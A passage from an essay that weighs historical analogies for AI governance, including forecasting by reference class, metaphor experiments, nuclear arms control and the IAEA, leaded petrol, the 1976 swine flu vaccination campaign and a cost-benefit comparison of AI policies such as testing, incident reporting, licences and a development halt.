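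Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for a procedure. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that the experts had little advantage. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 per cent of high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 per cent of low-confidence ones. The difference could be due to chance, as there were only 103 forecasts, but it gives no reason to trust confident forecasts more.

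The procedure should work about as well as it did here for a near-term question about AI, such as whether two companies will settle a lawsuit next year. But much of what helped these experts is missing for questions about the long-range danger of advanced AI. There have been thousands of strikes and takeovers, and some of the experts had taken part in similar disputes, whereas nobody has direct experience of a technology that matches people at most intellectual work.

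Another difficulty is that the way a case is described can affect which analogies people think of. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to a bigger subject, what they called the "global warming alarm movement". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". The description alone is a problem, because someone asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will tend to think of false alarms, whereas someone asked about a pollutant that builds up slowly might think of lead in petrol. The first step of Green and Armstrong's procedure calls for a description that people with opposing biases have helped to write. A study of AI could go wrong in the same way if it asked for cases similar to "AI hype" or to "an extinction threat".

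### Why reference class forecasting needs many cases

Green and Armstrong recount that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team on a curriculum for Israeli schools. He asked everyone how long it would take to prepare a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member of the team to think of similar projects. The member said that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The member had known about the earlier teams when he made his own forecast, but he hadn't used that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

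Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI prepared guidance for the British Department for Transport based on 252 projects, 46 of them railways. They advised adding 40 per cent to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

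One early use was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost estimate of £255 million. Adding 40 per cent gives £357 million, and adding 57 per cent gives about £400 million. If the new line resembled the old ones, the engineers didn't need to predict problems such as a burst pipe or a quarrel with a contractor, because past overruns already included their effects.

The method needs finished projects because those still under way may have their worst overruns ahead of them. It needs many because a few tell us very little about how often something goes wrong. Suppose that three past technologies resembled AI and none did grave harm. If the true rate of grave harm is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases escape it is

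(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the rate of grave harm, *p*, were 63 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that three cases all turned out harmless. Three harmless precedents therefore can't rule out that most such technologies do grave harm. Forty-six harmless cases would cast the same doubt on any rate above about 6 per cent. These figures assume that the cases are independent and that we know which ones to count. For AI, even the second assumption is disputed, because of the reference class problem.

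So Flyvbjerg's method transfers well to some questions about the AI industry, such as what a new data centre will cost or how late it will open, but it can't give a figure for the danger of superintelligence. Some long-range forecasting is still possible. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored political forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. The spread of nuclear weapons was slow and already had a history, which made it easier to forecast than a technology with no close precedent.

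### Crime as a beast or a virus

Most people meet an analogy for AI as a word or phrase in a news story, not as a worked-out argument. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the Stanford psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether a metaphor could change what people thought should be done about crime. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus or wild beast in a city. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, but to hunt the beast and kill or cage it.

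In the first main experiment, 485 students read about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same crime figures. The beast group was more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and the virus group was more likely to suggest tackling causes such as poverty. In the second experiment, with 347 people online, changing a single word was enough to affect what people suggested.

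Three further experiments tried to explain the effect. When 312 people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, their suggestions didn't differ whichever word they were given, so the word alone was apparently not enough. Another 185 people, asked which of four topics to investigate, such as schools or the police, tended to choose one that fitted the metaphor they had read. The metaphor had no effect on the choices of 190 others when it came in the last sentence, which suggests that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what follows.

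Participants nearly always said the crime figures had influenced them, although both groups had read the same figures. If this is right, asking people whether an analogy swayed them is a poor way to find out whether it did.

In a follow-up study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) asked people to choose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) tested this version in four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a report with no metaphor, removed other wording that might support the metaphors, and in two of the experiments also asked for people's preferences beforehand. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw.

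Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion about crime had shifted, so researchers needed up-to-date measures of how people saw the solutions. With new materials, they still found an effect. Their explanation is plausible, but an effect that depends on when people are asked and which solutions they are offered is less impressive than the "powerful influence" they claimed in 2011. Overall, it seems that one word can sometimes shift opinions about an unfamiliar problem, though probably only modestly.

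Explicit historical analogies seem to have a modest effect too. Blair and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a president explained a foreign policy decision. The share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when he used a historical analogy than when he used none. Analogies raised this share more than appeals to intuition did, but no more than other reasoned justifications, such as experts' advice. Blair and colleagues also note that most earlier studies had found weak effects or none.

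All these studies measure whether a comparison changes people's opinions, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer for Addison.

### What people compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They surveyed 12,933 people in twelve separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers then merged similar groups into twenty common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

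Cheng and colleagues used language models to score the metaphors. Over the period, the scores rose by 34 per cent for human-likeness and 41 per cent for warmth. People who compared AI with a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Together, the metaphors and the scores accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in trust and 18 per cent in willingness to use AI.

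Cheng and colleagues didn't assign metaphors to people, so they can't tell whether the metaphor or the distrust came first. An illustrator who thinks a company trained its model on her drawings without permission may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. The results therefore don't show how metaphors can be used to manipulate people's trust in AI, although *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, treats them as evidence of this. The changes over time are also hard to interpret, since the AI systems were changing too.

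Some experiments have found that the way an AI system is described can affect how people see it. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues gave people different metaphors for the same kind of chatbot, which was in fact operated by a person. People who expected something like a toddler rated it more highly after using it than people who expected a trained professional, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues found that calling a system "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or a "computer program" changed how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. Neither experiment compared AI with nuclear weapons or measured views on regulation.

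Research on the language of AI safety seems to be at an earlier stage. *Metaphors for AI* identifies safety terms such as "guardrails" as a gap in the academic literature. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers 49 categories for classifying metaphors in AI policy debates. These could help researchers describe the debate consistently, but they can't show whether calling AI a "race" makes people care less about safety.

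Researchers could easily test whether historical comparisons change people's views of AI. They could give everyone the same facts about AI, then tell one randomly chosen group that it resembles nuclear weapons, another that it resembles electricity, and a third neither. They could then ask each group how dangerous AI is and how strictly governments should regulate it. They should ask again a month later, because a change of opinion that fades by then matters less. Even a large effect would show only that the comparison persuades people, and those who heard about nuclear weapons might still have the more accurate view.

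### Better ways to use an analogy

The simplest improvement is to consider several analogies. Green and Armstrong's most accurate experts had at least two, although their experience may have mattered more. A 1999 experiment by Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner provides better evidence. Management students who compared two negotiation cases were nearly three times as likely to use the underlying principle in a later negotiation as students who studied the same cases separately. Comparing cases makes it easier to see the principle they share despite their different details, but it can't correct a biased choice of cases. Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, so anyone can find several that support the same conclusion. At least one should therefore come from somebody who disagrees.

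People should also list the differences before they draw a conclusion. Ball's list was good, but he presented it to colleagues who already believed in an analogy. Green and Armstrong made listing differences part of their procedure, but didn't test how much it contributed. Some support comes from a 1984 study by Charles Lord and colleagues, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about it. Asking participants to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but it helped much more to ask how they would have judged each study if it had found the opposite. The equivalent question for an analogy is whether you would still think the similarity was relevant if the historical case had turned out differently.

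Recalling past cases helps more when people connect them with the present one. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment by Roger Buehler and colleagues in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take. People who thought of similar past tasks were less over-optimistic, especially if they described how those tasks related to the new one.

Finally, people who rely on an analogy can say in advance what would make them abandon it. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended this in *Thinking in Time* (1986), calling it "Alexander's question" after Russell Alexander, a public health specialist who advised the American government on swine flu in 1976 and asked what new information would justify changing the plan. Nobody seems to have measured how much the question improves decisions, but asking it takes almost no effort and gives people some of the feedback they otherwise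 lack on long-range questions.

Suppose someone expects AI to change the economy slowly because electricity did. They could also compare AI with smartphones, which spread much faster. They could then note the main difference between electricity and AI, which is that factory owners had to rebuild before electric motors paid off, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot today. Next, they could pick something to watch, such as the share of companies in McKinsey's survey that report any effect of AI on their earnings. They might decide now to drop the electricity analogy if that share passes 60 per cent by August 2028. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but writing it down makes it harder to change later.

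## What policies have the comparisons supported, and what have mistakes cost?

A bad historical comparison does little harm in an essay, but officials or judges can do much more by acting on it or by ignoring a comparison that was right.

### How a comparison becomes a rule

A court facing something new usually looks for the closest thing it already has rules for. Matthijs Maas gives an example in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. In the mid-2000s, people complained to American courts that search engines were censoring them. Judges tended to treat search results like a newspaper's editorials, which favoured the search companies because the constitution protects an editor's choice of what to print. In 2007 a federal court in Delaware rejected a man's demand that Google and its rivals carry his political advertisements, partly because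 of an earlier ruling about a Florida newspaper. The man would have had a better case if the judge had compared search engines to telephone companies, which must carry everyone's calls.

The telephone comparison also has critics. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) complains that officials have regulated broadband like an old telephone monopoly, although several kinds of network can now provide it. This objection is fair where people have a choice of provider but weak elsewhere.

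Judges now have to make a similar choice about chatbots. Section 230 of a 1996 American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that a chatbot's maker may get some of this protection if judges see the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for whatever it writes if they see it as an author. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a different comparison, letting a mother who had sued the company Character.AI over her son's suicide argue that its chatbot app was a defective product.

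Comparisons can also influence policy long before a case reaches court. The US military came to treat the internet as a "domain" of war alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, since the military had other reasons to want one.

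### Copying the nuclear inspectors

Nuclear models dominate proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe or a conflict over AI, according to Hatz. She sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address. Some study the years when scientists first realised that a bomb was possible. Some address rivalry between great powers, and one proposes that countries deter each other from rushing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. Others look for models for international institutions or for national safety rules like those for nuclear power stations.

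People can reach different conclusions about AI depending on which part of nuclear history they compare it to. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) predicts that AI regulation will resemble nuclear arms control rather than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb. Someone who compared AI to nuclear power would expect regulation to hold AI back much more.

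The most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Altman was considering a similar body for AI in 2026. Most of the works Hatz reviewed that discuss the idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to find than uranium and changes faster than an international body can. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI the way they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

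Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that counting chips might make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons, if governments prepared the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on chips, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

Counting chips does little to control AI models that are already public, and encryption may be a better comparison for those. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* includes encryption as one of its four cases, along with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Supporters of one program, PGP, printed its code in a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan into a computer. The weights of a large AI model would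 not fit in a book, but anyone can copy them once they are online.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous atomic work, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

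Hatz argues that researchers can learn from such a case even if AI is very different from nuclear weapons. They can borrow concepts, such as the problem of who gives something up first, which arises in any agreement between rivals. They can also learn what to avoid. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would find an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead equally unfair. Finally, the plan makes drastic proposals easier to discuss. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb, so someone who proposes international control of AI chips can say that a government has offered something as drastic before.

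A critic could object that, with these uses, no fact about AI could count against making the comparison. If AI resembles nuclear weapons, we copy the policy, and if it doesn't, we learn from the difference.

Hatz is right that it is useful to know why a policy would fail, but some of her three uses are more open to criticism than others. The warning from the Baruch Plan is an argument from analogy. It assumes that Boudreaux and colleagues have correctly explained the Soviet refusal, and that China, for example, would see an American plan for AI the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Soviet leaders were already working on a bomb and might have refused any plan. Nobody can tell from one case which of these causes mattered most.

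Using the plan to widen the options can hardly fail, because it requires very little similarity between the past case and AI. For the same reason, it is no evidence that any of those options would work. The usefulness of the concepts is harder to judge, because somebody has to check in each case whether they help people predict or notice something about AI that they would otherwise have missed.

### The 2026 debate over pace

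By 2026 much of the argument about AI policy was about how fast companies should develop more powerful systems. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) used the language of the Cold War in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* to describe "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He saw little sign of an arms control agreement for AI.

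The case for agreeing to limits depends on the kind of race. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, so both may be better off if they agree to limits. In a race with a finishing line, the leader has little reason to agree. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. The AI race does have a finishing line if the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting control over everyone else. If rivals can match each new system within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, coming first is much less valuable and there is less to lose by slowing down.

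In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses history to argue against new laws for AI. He says that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have responded to inventions with wonder, then fear, and then laws that protect established companies and suppress experiments. He concludes that it is "the future that needs protection from the law". But his elevator example also supports a different conclusion, because safety brakes and regular inspections are a large part of why people now step into elevators without worrying.

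### Do fears of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

Comparing AI with the atom bomb directs attention to systems more powerful than today's, and O'Shaughnessy argued in 2023 that current products get too little attention as a result. The safety commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they largely left out the products the companies were already selling. When Altman proposed to Congress that AI be licensed, he said the licences were "not for what these models are capable of today", and he avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also feared that treating AI as a matter of national security would move decisions to forums that exclude civil rights groups.

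Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, gave the usual answer when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "we're allowed to have many problems at once", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He agreed that many past warnings about technology were wrong, but pointed out that those about nuclear weapons were right.

O'Shaughnessy had already conceded that governments could in theory deal with both catastrophic risks and present harms, but he argued that they have limited time, money and political support. The best evidence on this is indirect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. So fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to reduce the public's other concerns,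 but a parliamentary committee that is short of time may still have to choose between them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules both for software that screens job applicants and for the most powerful general models, so one law can at least cover both.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was competing with Ford and had a powerful new engine that knocked because the petrol ignited too early. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that adding tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. According to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013), alcohol worked equally well but was likely to be much less profitable. General Motors and its partners sold the additive as "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their advertising.

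Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust on busy roads would be a "serious menace to the public health". When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, but admitted that the company had no experimental data. General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines for animal tests, and the additive's maker got the right to approve the reports. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, refused to join the work and called for an unbiased investigation. He soon lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil, one of the partners.

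In October 1924 workers handling the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and 35 others had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol, but the day after the fifth death the Bureau reported that its animal tests showed no danger to the public. Other scientists replied that it had used too few animals for too short a time. At a government conference in 1925, Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal before anyone recognised the danger. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers, found no grounds for a ban and asked for more research. For the next few decades, nearly all of it came from the industry or scientists it paid.

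Henderson was right. Kovarik (2005) says in *Ethyl lead gas history* that about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. The government eventually acted partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to clean up exhaust fumes, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Officials also limited lead on health grounds, and the industry fought those limits up to the Supreme Court and lost. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that from 1976 the lead in Americans' blood fell closely in step with the lead in their petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead exposure, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

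The additive stopped the knocking, as its promoters had promised. The warning failed because the companies that profited also controlled the evidence, and nobody else was measuring the lead in people's blood. AI companies similarly know far more about their systems than outsiders do. But leaded petrol is a poor guide to how fast an AI catastrophe might happen. Lead did its damage slowly enough for governments to reverse the policy after fifty years, though they couldn't undo the harm to the children already poisoned.

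### How common are false alarms?

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Its supporters often cite leaded petrol. Critics, as Cambridge Network summarises them, call the principle a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death. They have published long lists of false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked 88 of these alleged cases for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected danger, and later evidence had to show with at least 67 per cent confidence that the danger wasn't there. Only four cases qualified:

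- an American decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned
- the warning labels that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- American reluctance to allow food companies to kill germs with radiation
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, and another third were still undecided. The rest failed for other reasons. For example, some people had feared that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, but no regulator had acted on that fear.

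Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their figures don't quite support this. Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but the undecided third, about 29 cases, is too large to leave out. If we count only the 29 or so real dangers and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms is

4 ÷ (4 + 29) ≈ 12 per cent

If regulators had acted in all the undecided cases too, and every one turned out to be harmless, the share would be

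(4 + 29) ÷ (4 + 29 + 29) ≈ 53 per cent

One of the undecided cases was whether mobile phones cause brain cancer. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the World Health Organization and concluded that phones probably don't.

The list also consists of critics' accusations, many of them careless. It can show that the critics exaggerated, but not how often precautionary rules are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner did not count missed warnings by the same method, and they were writing for a report that strongly favours precaution. Another chapter of that report, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to precaution to "vested interests" and to scientists who demand too much evidence.

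The definition also leaves out overreactions in which the danger is real but avoiding it does more harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear reactors and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. This wouldn't count as a false alarm, because nuclear accidents are a real danger, but closing the reactors probably did more harm than keeping them open would have.

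### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one thought to have caused the flu of 1918, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Officials also believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic, and some thought such epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. But by that pattern the next was due in 1979, so 1976 didn't fit it very well.

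David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, wanted to buy enough vaccine for everyone and use it before the next winter. President Ford agreed and set aside $135 million. This was not a foolish bet. The 1968 epidemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth the money whenever the chance of an epidemic was above

$135 million ÷ $3.9 billion ≈ 3.5 per cent

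If vaccination could prevent only half the loss, the chance had to be about 7 per cent. The calculation leaves out lives saved, which would strengthen the case for vaccination, and harm from the vaccine, which would weaken it.

Sencer's mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. Russell Alexander, the adviser behind "Alexander's question", wanted to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. He thought doctors should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to Hansen and Tickner, the committee never properly discussed that option. Sencer and a few others apparently rejected it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine by the time the main outbreaks began.

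Vaccination started in October. By then the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak, which was the kind of information Alexander had asked about. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans were vaccinated before the government stopped the program in December. It stopped because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case in 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

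### Which measures depend on the promises?

We can use the distinction between making the vaccine and injecting it to sort policies for AI. Let *p* be the chance that AI becomes as powerful as its promoters say, *B*<sub>1</sub> the average benefit of a measure if it does, *B*<sub>0</sub> its benefit if it doesn't, and *C* its cost. The measure is worthwhile if

*p* × *B*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *B*<sub>0</sub> > *C*

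A measure is worth taking if its benefits would exceed its cost whether or not AI disappoints, so people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on the measure. For example, everyone should want accident reporting if it costs 1 unit and brings benefits of 2 units if AI disappoints and 10 if it doesn't.

If *B*<sub>0</sub> is less than *C*, the measure is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*C* − *B*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>)

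Suppose, using invented numbers, that halting development costs 100 units and brings benefits of 5 if AI disappoints and 1,000 (*B*<sub>1</sub>) if it doesn't. The halt is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that AI doesn't disappoint, is above 95 ÷ 995, or about 10 per cent. If other countries carry on and the halt prevents only half as much harm, *B*<sub>1</sub> falls to 500 and *p* has to be above 19 per cent. *B*<sub>1</sub> also depends on how likely powerful AI is to be dangerous, so believing the promises isn't enough to justify a halt.

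| Measure | Benefit if AI disappoints | Benefit if AI becomes very powerful | Main costs and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Fewer faulty products | May reveal dangerous abilities | Expensive; may reassure people falsely |
| Incident reporting | Companies learn from each other's failures | Earlier signs that people are losing control | Lawsuits, leaked secrets, trivial reports |
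| Published safety plans | Customers can hold companies to them | Outsiders can look for gaps | Paperwork; may help attackers |
| Licences for training the largest models | Small | Governments can refuse a dangerous project | Hard on small companies; rules go out of date |
| Halting development | Very small | Possibly enormous, if nearly everyone complies | Lost benefits; rivals continue; hard to enforce |

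Testing the sepsis software that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals would have been worthwhile whether or not one believes in superintelligence. Reporting mistakes has worked well in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it promptly. AI companies have similar reasons to hide mistakes, so they may need similar protection. Hatz cites a proposal that companies decide in advance which events to report, which would also reduce trivial reports.

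Some people oppose even modest rules. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and security, argued that lawmakers are much more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting, and that their mistakes become permanent. Some mistakes do, but leaded petrol also stayed in use for fifty years because governments waited. People also learn little from waiting unless someone collects evidence, so those who favour it have a good reason to support incident reporting. The same applies to Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, which advises governments to focus on a technology's effects instead of broad fears about it. They can do this only if someone independent measures those effects.

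Licences and other rules for the largest models are harder to justify without some belief in the promises. O'Shaughnessy objects that licences would make it hard for small companies and open-source developers to compete. Deciding which models to cover is also difficult. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required risk assessments and the ability to shut a model down completely. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) argues that the bill repeated design flaws common in early attempts to regulate new technologies.

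A fixed number of operations has an obvious weakness. Maas gives the example of American export controls from the 1990s, which set limits for "high-performance computers" as if computers would stay the same. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a model as good as one that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only

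10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>3</sup> = 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>

and the rule would no longer cover it. California passed a milder law in 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It uses the same number, but tells officials to review its definitions every year.

Of the proposed policies, halting development depends most on whether the promises are true. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake, so they consider a halt worthwhile even if it does great damage. Opponents reply that a halt would delay new medicines and give the lead to whichever country ignored it. Riley, in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*, argues that AI doesn't justify "draconian regulations" because it hasn't lived up to the hype by curing cancer or doubling the human lifespan. Slow progress weakens the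 case for a halt, because it lowers *p*, but not the case for testing or incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, partly because a halt could be aimed at a superintelligence that never arrives. Henry IV's ban on making gold was also aimed at a power that never arrived, and it may have driven ordinary metal refiners abroad.

The closest equivalent to storing the vaccine is preparing for a halt without starting one. Governments could keep records of where the most advanced chips are, require companies to practise shutting their systems down, and work out with rivals how each could check that the other had stopped. These preparations would cost far less than a halt and would save time if one became necessary. But they help only if people can act quickly once a warning comes, as Sencer feared about stored vaccine, and with AI there may be no clear warning.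 They would also give governments a new power over computing, which some would probably use for other purposes.
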